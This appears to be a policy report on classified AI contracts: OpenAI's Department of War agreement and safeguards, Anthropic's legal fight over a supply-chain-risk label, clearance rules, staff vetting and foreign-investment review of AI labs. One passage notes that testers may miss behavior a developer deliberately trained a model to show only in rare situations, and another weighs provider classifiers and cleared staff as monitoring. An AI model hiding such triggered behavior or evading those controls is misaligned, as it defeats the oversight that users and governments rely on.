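OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is the fullest public account of a classified AI contract. The company lists three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies on four safeguards:

- OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones.
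- It runs its own safety controls, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.
- The contract restricts some uses, and OpenAI can end it if the government breaks the terms.

The quoted contract language is weaker than the list of banned uses. It lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If policy allowed a particular weapon to select targets without a person, this clause would not forbid OpenAI's model from directing it, and OpenAI would have to rely on its other safeguards.

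OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That is probably true of a drone that must keep working after losing its radio link. But a weapon with a working link could take instructions from a model in a distant data center, so the cloud-only rule makes this use harder but doesn't rule it out.

The company also states that later changes in law or policy cannot loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published excerpts only partly support this. They date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (January 25, 2023) but elsewhere refer to "applicable" laws and directives without a date. A government lawyer could argue that those words include future versions. The contract may contain a clause that settles the matter, but OpenAI has not published one.

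On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys from companies. This improves on the earlier excerpt, which forbade only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for a system that collects Americans' data while looking for something else. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

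Outsiders can compare OpenAI's promises with the excerpts, as above, but they can't check whether the excerpts leave out an exception, what the classifiers block or how often military users run into them. OpenAI writes that its setup allows it to "independently verify" compliance, but this means verification by OpenAI itself. Its cleared staff might see a violation, but they could not lawfully describe classified details to the public. They could report it through official channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. If OpenAI ended the contract, the public might learn only that it had done so.

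The terms give OpenAI more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI runs safety controls that should be able to stop a request, while Anthropic had only a contractual promise from users whose prompts it could not see. It is unclear whether the May agreement kept OpenAI's February safeguards, or whether the other seven companies received similar terms. OpenAI had asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab.

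### Anthropic refuses "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test of whether a lab can refuse the government's terms. It began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

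Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, agrees, arguing that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

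This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, and Anthropic offered several times to help the department switch. But on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he threatened to either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defense, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

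The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and forbade anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. That could have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

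### What the supply-chain laws let officials withhold

Hegseth's formal decisions, dated March 3, relied on two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems and keep some of its reasons secret.

Section 3252 of title 10 applies to the military's national security systems. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The secretary may also limit disclosure of the reasons after finding that the risk of disclosing them outweighs the risk of withholding them. In that case, officials tell the affected parties only what is needed to carry out the exclusion, and the law bars bid protests and court review of the action.

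Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the executive branch. Officials ordinarily have to notify the company and give it 30 days to respond, but they need to share their reasons only to the extent that national security and law enforcement allow. In an urgent case, they can act first and send the notice later. The company may then petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The government can show the judges classified evidence that the company never sees.

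Anthropic received a letter on March 4 but did not get the underlying decision papers until it sued. In the main one, a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then filed the memo publicly in court, so the case did not test how much of its reasoning a judge would let the Pentagon keep secret.

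### A win in California and a loss in Washington

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in the federal trial court in San Francisco and one in the D.C. Circuit, because the two laws have different routes for judicial review.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 label. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order every military contractor to boycott Anthropic.

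Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after installation, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company.

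Lin also found that the Pentagon had not acted as if it really feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". Lin also cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model by April. This is strong evidence that at least some officials did not consider the company an enemy.

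The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued, although it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

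Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the decision "a spectacular overreach".

The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims.

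The wording of the two laws helps explain why the two results can coexist. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A domestic company that disagrees with the government fits section 4713 much more easily. But the wording cannot explain why the courts also disagreed about the First Amendment and fair procedure.

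The majority's concern about black boxes has some merit. Testers may miss a behavior that a developer has deliberately trained a model to show only in rare situations, so the Pentagon has to trust its suppliers to some extent. But that is true of every developer, including OpenAI and Google. The only difference the government identified in the California case was that it distrusted Anthropic, and much of its evidence for that distrust was Anthropic's public criticism. Lin's reading is more convincing on the facts. However, the D.C. Circuit was applying a broader statute, and courts often defer to the military in wartime.

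Critics fear that the ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The technology trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

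On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch.

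In the California case, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Whether a lab can refuse

For now, Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with defense contractors' commercial operations. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the military.

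Even a partial exclusion can be expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defense-related revenue by at least half and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the label. Trade associations told the court that contractors had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and their members feared similar treatment.

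A lab can therefore refuse the Pentagon's terms without breaking any law, but it risks losing the military market and frightening its other customers. Anthropic could bear that risk because it had a large commercial business, but a smaller lab that depended on defense contracts would find it much harder. The military still got frontier AI on other terms after Anthropic refused. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Anthropic was not among the eight companies on the May list.

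The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and neither side objected to classification. For about two years, Anthropic had accepted that it could not see what defense and intelligence users asked its models. No frontier lab is publicly known to have turned down a classified contract because of the secrecy itself.

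## Security clearances for AI companies and their staff

A lab that wins a classified contract cannot start the classified work until the government has cleared both the company and the people who will do that work. The National Industrial Security Program sets the rules, which are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An executive order created the program in 1993 to replace separate schemes at different agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs it for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, estimates that DCSA covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

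### How a company gets a facility clearance

Despite its name, a facility clearance is granted to a company. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for one itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a government purpose. A lab therefore cannot get cleared just because it might want military work later, although the need can arise as early as the bidding stage.

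According to a Department of Defense briefing, the sponsor's request includes DD Form 254 whether sponsorship comes before or after the contract award. The form states the contract's classification terms, including the highest level of information the company will see and the guidance on what counts as classified. For an AI contract, that guidance could determine whether classification covers a model's logs or only the documents users give it.

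The company then completes Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about its foreign owners, creditors, contracts and other ties. If the answers reveal too much foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), DCSA will not clear the company until it accepts remedies. NISPPAC (2026), the minutes of the program's advisory committee, records a complaint that one question about agreements with foreign persons is so broad that answering it takes months. The question could be especially burdensome for a frontier lab with customers in most of the world.

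Three key managers must hold personal clearances: the senior manager with ultimate authority over the operation, a facility security officer, and an official in charge of detecting insider threats. One person may hold more than one of these posts. DCSA also examines everyone else who can influence the company's management, such as directors and majority shareholders. It either requires them to get clearances or lets the board formally exclude them from classified information. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a recruiter's guide by Jones, points out that an investor with a veto on the board counts as a key manager.

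DCSA then decides whether to clear the company, which must be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. The company must also pose no unacceptable risk to national security "in the judgment of" the agency, which leaves officials much discretion. DCSA can grant an interim clearance while investigations continue, and a full clearance has no expiry date.

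### Inspections and reporting duties

DCSA generally reviews cleared facilities every 12 to 18 months. Its inspectors usually give notice but may arrive unannounced, and they may examine every area under the company's control. The program rules on eCFR also require the company to report:

- possible espionage or sabotage at any of its locations, to the FBI
- changes in its ownership or key managers
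- lost or compromised classified information
- suspicious approaches to cleared employees, and adverse information about those employees
- any employee who no longer wants access to classified information, and the reason.

The last duty could affect an engineer who leaves a military AI project on ethical grounds, because the lab would have to tell DCSA why the engineer left.

The agency has 479 industrial security staff to oversee more than 12,500 cleared facilities. In fiscal 2025 it conducted over 4,600 reviews and documented 815 security violations, such as classified files appearing on unclassified computers. It rarely expels a company. Jones cites budget papers showing 24 invalidations and no revocations that year. A company with an invalidated clearance cannot win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

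### How long clearances take

DCSA does not publish an average time for facility clearances. It issued 1,132 in fiscal 2025, according to Jones, and returns about two-thirds of companies' packages as incomplete. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. Under a three-year plan, DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their packages, which excludes the time a company takes to assemble a correct package.

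Personal clearances are easier to measure. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports the averages that DCSA presented in September 2026 for contractors' employees:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

DCSA's older figures covered only the fastest cases, so comparing them with the newer figures would exaggerate any slowdown. In a separate review of seven agencies, GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analyzed were inaccurate.

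These figures are rough, but the waits are long for an industry that releases new models every few months. A lab that hires an engineer for a Top Secret deployment may have replaced the model before the engineer is cleared to work on it. DCSA may grant temporary access while the clearance is pending, but only to American citizens with no adverse information on file.

### Who can hold a personal clearance

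Before seeing classified information, an employee needs a favorable decision from the government, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. The employer must request clearances for as few people as the work requires and may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. A lab therefore could not use the program to vet its entire research team.

The head of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told the advisory committee that 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. His office gives contractors' employees a hearing before the government denies or revokes a clearance. Over the previous year, it had reviewed 1,024 draft statements of reasons for denial or revocation and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

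Vetting continues after the clearance decision. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 and now relies on continuous record checks. About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, though ClearanceJobs puts the figure at 984,000.

Only American citizens can hold a clearance. A foreign national may receive a Limited Access Authorization if a specific contract urgently needs their rare skills and no suitable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* explains that this access goes no higher than Secret and ends with the project. The authorization also excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons data and anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's own country.

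The Canadian researcher from the export-control example could perhaps join a Secret logistics project on these terms, but not a Top Secret or intelligence deployment. A green card would exempt her from the deemed-export rule, but the clearance rules treat permanent residents as foreign nationals.

### Nondisclosure agreements and prepublication review

The usual nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, is between the employee and the government, so the lab cannot waive it. It binds the employee for life unless the government grants a written release. An employee who is unsure whether something is classified must ask an authorized official before disclosing it. The government can claim any money the employee earns from an unauthorized disclosure.

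Prepublication review requires people to show the government their writing before they publish it. Employees with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, sign an additional agreement to submit any writing that touches on that information, even fiction. The reviewing agency has 30 working days to respond. Employees who have signed only Standard Form 312 have no general duty to submit their writing. But their company needs approval before it publishes even unclassified information about a classified contract, so a lab researcher could not publish a paper on how a model behaved in a Secret deployment without that approval.

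Courts are much more willing to enforce these promises than to impose a prior restraint on a newspaper. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review, although the government did not argue that the book contained classified information. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected five former national security employees' First Amendment challenge to the review system. An AI researcher who accepts clearance for intelligence work therefore gives up more freedom to publish than the government could probably take by order.

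### What a facility clearance covers

A facility clearance makes one legal entity eligible to receive classified information up to a certain level. It does not entitle every employee to see that information, and the company needs separate approval to store it. It also does not classify the company's own research or weights, so a cleared lab can keep developing its commercial models with uncleared staff, including foreign nationals, and publish research unrelated to the classified work.

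Some duties, however, affect the whole company. A cleared lab has to disclose its foreign ties, report changes of ownership and open its premises to inspectors, even if only ten of its employees do classified work. Those ten also cannot tell their other colleagues a classified fact, even if it would improve the commercial model.

The company may ask DCSA to end its clearance. It must then return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed, but its employees' nondisclosure agreements remain in force.

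### How companies wall off classified work

Companies commonly put classified work in a subsidiary. DCSA processes the parent and subsidiary separately and decides whether the parent also needs a clearance. If so, the parent's clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. If the parent doesn't need one, the subsidiary's staff can keep classified information from the parent's managers. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Google went to their separate public-sector companies.

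A company can also exclude uncleared directors from classified information. The board must adopt a resolution, in wording set by the rules, stating that these directors will have no access to it and that their position does not let them "adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts. This arrangement makes sense for an investor with no interest in the work, but it suits a director whose job is to oversee safety poorly. That director could not see evidence of how the military uses the model and would have to leave decisions about the classified work to cleared colleagues.

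Companies usually keep classified work physically separate by using a secure room and a separate computer network. An industry member told the advisory committee that accrediting such facilities takes 12 to 18 months. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some of their own storage areas under DCSA's procedures. A pilot program also lets small contractors and universities rent classified systems. Many companies avoid needing a secure facility of their own by keeping no classified material on site. Jones, citing GAO, reports that roughly 5,000 sites, about 40 percent of the program, operate this way. This arrangement could suit a lab whose model runs in a cloud company's classified data center, because the lab's cleared engineers could work there or at the customer's offices.

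### Clearances at five AI companies

There is little public evidence about which AI companies hold facility clearances. Program rules forbid contractors to advertise their clearances, so a company that doesn't mention one may still have it. A classified deployment doesn't prove that the model's developer is cleared either, because a cleared cloud company or contractor may handle all the classified work.

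| Company | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company says that cleared engineers and safety researchers support its military work | How many there are, at what level, and which OpenAI company holds the clearance |
| Anthropic | A court ruling states that it got a facility clearance | Its level, the number of cleared staff, and its status since the dispute with the Pentagon |
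| Google | It has an agreement to supply AI for Secret and Top Secret systems | Whether its model researchers hold clearances or only its cloud and public-sector staff |
| Microsoft | It runs a Top Secret cloud, which requires a clearance at that level | Which of its AI staff can see how customers use the models |
| SpaceX's xAI | SpaceX launches classified satellites and has an agreement like Google's | Whether the people who build xAI's models have clearances |

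OpenAI's evidence is the most useful for judging oversight because only it mentions safety researchers. OpenAI says its cleared staff help make its limits more enforceable than those in earlier contracts. That depends on what these people can see and whether they can stop a use they object to, and a clearance doesn't guarantee them either the access or the authority.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

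Clearances leave out most of the people who build frontier models, since these people do no classified work. In early June 2026, President Trump offered labs another form of vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, to help protect the most advanced AI. The possible forms of help include:

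- sharing intelligence about threats
- testing models' defenses together
- strengthening the security of data centers
- "assisting with personnel vetting".

The memorandum does not say who would be vetted or to what standard. Some of the administration's wider policy may be secret, because Trump ordered a classified annex due within 90 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* interprets the partnerships as voluntary. Another part of the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies concern matters such as suppliers' power to disable military AI, and none requires a lab to vet its staff. A lab could therefore decline the help without breaking the memorandum's terms, though it might worry about how officials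 would react after the June export order.

Government help could make it easier for AI labs to check workers for foreign influence. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator to check a worker must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation.

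That would protect intelligence sources, but it would create a new kind of secrecy inside private companies. An employee could lose access to a model, and perhaps a job, for reasons that neither the employee nor the lab was allowed to know. Employees of contractors get a hearing before they lose a clearance. A fair vetting scheme would need something similar, which the memorandum does not provide.

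### Barring or vetting foreign staff

According to Just Security, The Information reported that some officials had considered going further by barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of the president's June executive order on AI. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic imposed such a bar on two models for about two weeks.

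One argument for a ban is that a single employee who can copy a model's weights could give a rival the result of an enormous investment. Another is that a foreign government can put pressure on its citizens abroad through their families at home. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A ban is also simple to apply, whereas vetting can miss a careful spy.

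But a ban could seriously damage the labs it is meant to protect. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure overstates how many people a ban would affect, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, a much smaller loss could stall important projects, and China is recruiting the same people. A ban would also do nothing about American citizens who steal secrets for money, whereas limits on who can copy model weights, and alarms when somebody tries, work against thieves of any nationality.

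Just Security proposes scaling background checks to each employee's level of access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test for dangerous capabilities would face questions about their travel, business ties and contacts in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would undergo an investigation close to that for a government clearance. The lab would also log staff prompts to its internal models and the responses.

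This is the better proposal, because it concentrates on the people who could do the most harm and lets the rest keep working. Nationality would still be a factor, however. The arms-export rules set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals, so Just Security accepts that labs may have to exclude them from some work meant to draw weapons-related answers from a model, such as certain tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks.

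## Security terms attached to foreign investment in AI companies

Two federal bodies can require a lab that takes foreign money to limit what its investors can see. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) looks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) at companies that hold or want a facility clearance. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews individual investments, including those in companies that do no government work. Both can review the same investment.

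### Foreign ownership of cleared companies

After a company reports its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, DCSA decides whether those ties put the company under FOCI. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. That power can come from a contract as well as from shares.

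Officials then weigh the size of the stake, any foreign government involvement, that country's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the information the company would handle. Even a small stake can matter. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation* puts the usual starting point at 5 percent and adds that a veto over board decisions may call for a stronger remedy.

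The lightest of the five remedies is a board resolution. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10 percent of the voting stock but cannot appoint a director. The board acknowledges the investor and denies that person classified or controlled information, according to the Department of Energy's *FOCI Mitigation Agreement Definitions*. The other remedies change who runs the company:

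| Remedy | Investor's position | Effect on the board | Effect on access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no right to a director | None | The investor gets no classified information |
| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to a director | At least one independent American joins the investor's director | The company's own access stays the same |
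| Special security agreement | Majority stake or effective control | Independent Americans outnumber the investor's directors | The company may need extra approval for the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement | Majority stake or effective control | Approved Americans vote the investor's shares | The company's own access stays the same |
| Voting trust | Majority stake or effective control | Approved Americans hold legal title to the shares and vote them | The company's own access stays the same |

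Outside directors, who are independent Americans, need security clearances and DCSA's approval, according to 2023 slides from NDIA, a defense industry association. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the foreign owner gives up most ownership rights but can still profit from the business.

Every remedy except the board resolution also requires a permanent Government Security Committee on the board. *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from the compliance company ISI, warns of friction because outside directors must both shield their company from foreign influence and serve its shareholders. At an AI lab, for example, a director representing the foreign investor might want to know how a model failed on a Secret network before voting to release its successor. The outside directors would have to withhold the classified details.

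### Section 847 and unclassified contracts

Congress decided in section 847 of the 2020 defense authorization act to extend ownership review to larger unclassified contracts. On May 7, 2026, the Pentagon proposed a rule to carry this out. The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 contractors and subcontractors (*DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes this as a nearly 20-fold expansion.

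A proposed Defense Department rule would require companies to disclose their foreign ties and ultimate owners before receiving awards above $5 million, and to keep the information current, according to Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026). They would use Standard Form 328, as cleared companies do. If officials found a risk, the company would have 90 days to put remedies in place, as Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures* explains.

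The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, when its comment period closed. By then the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to lower the threshold to $500,000 in its version of the 2027 defense bill, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

Frontier labs could avoid much of this because the proposal exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides otherwise. An ordinary chatbot subscription would probably qualify for the exemption, but a model built for the military might not. The rule would amend procurement regulations that ordinarily do not govern "other transactions", the flexible agreements the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. OpenAI received its $200 million award in 2025 under one of these agreements.

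### Which AI deals CFIUS can review

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These smaller investments must give the investor a board seat, the right to observe the board or nominate a member, access to private technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data, so CFIUS cannot review a passive minority stake.

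A lab's weights may not be enough to make it a critical-technology business. The definition, reproduced in CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, relies on export controls, and no entry on the Commerce Control List specifically covers model weights. The definition does include emerging technologies controlled under the 2018 export law. Lutnick cited that law in his June letter, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were arguably critical technologies for 18 days. Many labs could qualify anyway because they have built military software or collected health information from more than a million users.

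Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can open a case itself, even after a deal has closed. In 2025 it identified thousands of unreported deals, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

### How officials negotiate an agreement

CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal after accepting a full notice, and can add up to 45 more to investigate it. Officials may demand security terms only if an analysis of the deal's risks justifies them. The parties can accept the terms, propose others or abandon the deal. If nothing resolves the risk, CFIUS can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or order the investor to sell.

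Negotiations often outlast the deadlines, so parties withdraw and refile their notices to gain time. They withdrew 61 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51. Another seven deals ended because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or the parties rejected its proposals. Companies have limited recourse in court. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a company is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but that courts cannot review the president's underlying decision.

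Many of the terms that CFIUS adopted in 2025 would suit an AI lab:

- limits on sharing intellectual property, trade secrets and technical information, which could cover code and weights
- separate computer networks and access only for authorized people
- a security officer, director or board observer whom the government has approved, usually an American citizen
- advance approval for visits by foreign nationals
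- restrictions on communication between the company and its investor
- independent audits and annual reports
- government consent before the investor increases its stake or rights.

At least one agency monitors each agreement, often with the help of an outside monitor paid by the company. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. For a serious breach, CFIUS can fine a company up to $5 million, the value of the deal or, in some cases, the value of the offender's stake, whichever is greatest. The largest fine it has announced was $60 million, in 2024, against the phone company T-Mobile for failing to prevent or promptly report unauthorized access to data. But CFIUS acknowledges that many breaches bring no penalty.

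Security agreements are less common than they were a few years ago. CFIUS cleared 15 deals with such agreements in 2025, or about 7 percent of notices. The law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives shares of about 8 percent for 2024, 15 percent for 2023 and 14 percent for 2022. In total, CFIUS adopted security measures for 25 notices in 2025, but the other ten mostly involved abandoned deals or temporary protections during a review.

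President Trump's February 2025 America First Investment Policy criticized complex and open-ended agreements, but Dechert points out that their decline began before he took office. The lower share does not necessarily mean that reviews have become easier. DLA Piper (2026) notes that some risks are too fundamental or too hard to monitor for any agreement to resolve.

### A Gulf fund buys 12 percent

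Suppose a Gulf sovereign wealth fund buys 12 percent of a cleared American lab and gets ordinary voting shares but no board seat, technical information or special say in decisions. CFIUS probably cannot review the purchase, because the fund neither controls the lab nor gains any of the rights that would let CFIUS review a noncontrolling investment.

The lab would still have to report the fund to DCSA on Standard Form 328, and DCSA would probably require a board resolution denying the fund access to classified information. DCSA might ask for more because a foreign government owns the fund. The lab's researchers would notice little change.

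CFIUS can review the investment if the fund also gets a board seat and the lab deals in critical technology or sensitive data. Filing would probably be voluntary, because the rule that requires it for some government-backed investments applies only when the investor acquires at least 25 percent of the votes. But filing could become mandatory if the Commerce Department required a license to export the lab's technology to the fund's country.

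CFIUS might let the fund's director vote on budgets and executive pay but exclude them from meetings about training methods. It could also deny the fund's staff access to the code and require an audit of who had opened the weights. DCSA would probably want a security control agreement, with an outside director and a security committee for the classified work. The fund would own 12 percent with or without the board seat, but the seat would bring much heavier supervision.

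Gulf investors are familiar with these reviews. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were involved in 61 CFIUS notices between 2023 and 2025, compared with 60 for Japan and 87 for China. The figures do not show how many of these notices concerned AI.

### Foreign money in frontier labs

Several frontier labs have taken money from foreign governments' investment funds. In December 2024, xAI named MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman among the investors in a funding round. MGX and the Japanese company SoftBank invested in OpenAI that year. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC among its investors in September 2025. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for warning about authoritarian governments while Abu Dhabi holds a stake in the company.

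These investments do not show that foreign governments control the labs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's stock market filing as leaving its founders largely in charge through a special class of shares. SpaceX's *S-1/A* states that Elon Musk would hold more than half the votes in elections for directors. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so he also controls that lab.

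Claims about Chinese money in SpaceX are much less certain. In February, Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the Pentagon to look into reports, based on court records, that middlemen had sold SpaceX shares to Chinese investors and that the company had secretly allowed Chinese investment. These are allegations, not official findings. In June, The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some American AI companies, including SpaceX, were excluding Chinese investors from their stock market listings. The companies may have chosen to do this themselves, so the report is not evidence of a CFIUS order.

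No CFIUS agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known. This is very weak evidence that none exists, because officials are normally barred from revealing even that a company has filed. The best-documented comparison is the AI chip maker Cerebras, which disclosed in its 2024 stock market filing a CFIUS review of an investment by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company. The two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive nonvoting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

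### Secrecy from investors and from the public

The security terms mainly keep information from investors. A frontier lab already keeps its weights and training code from the public, so denying a Gulf fund access to them does not change what the public can see. The lab can still publish a method unless its agreement forbids this.

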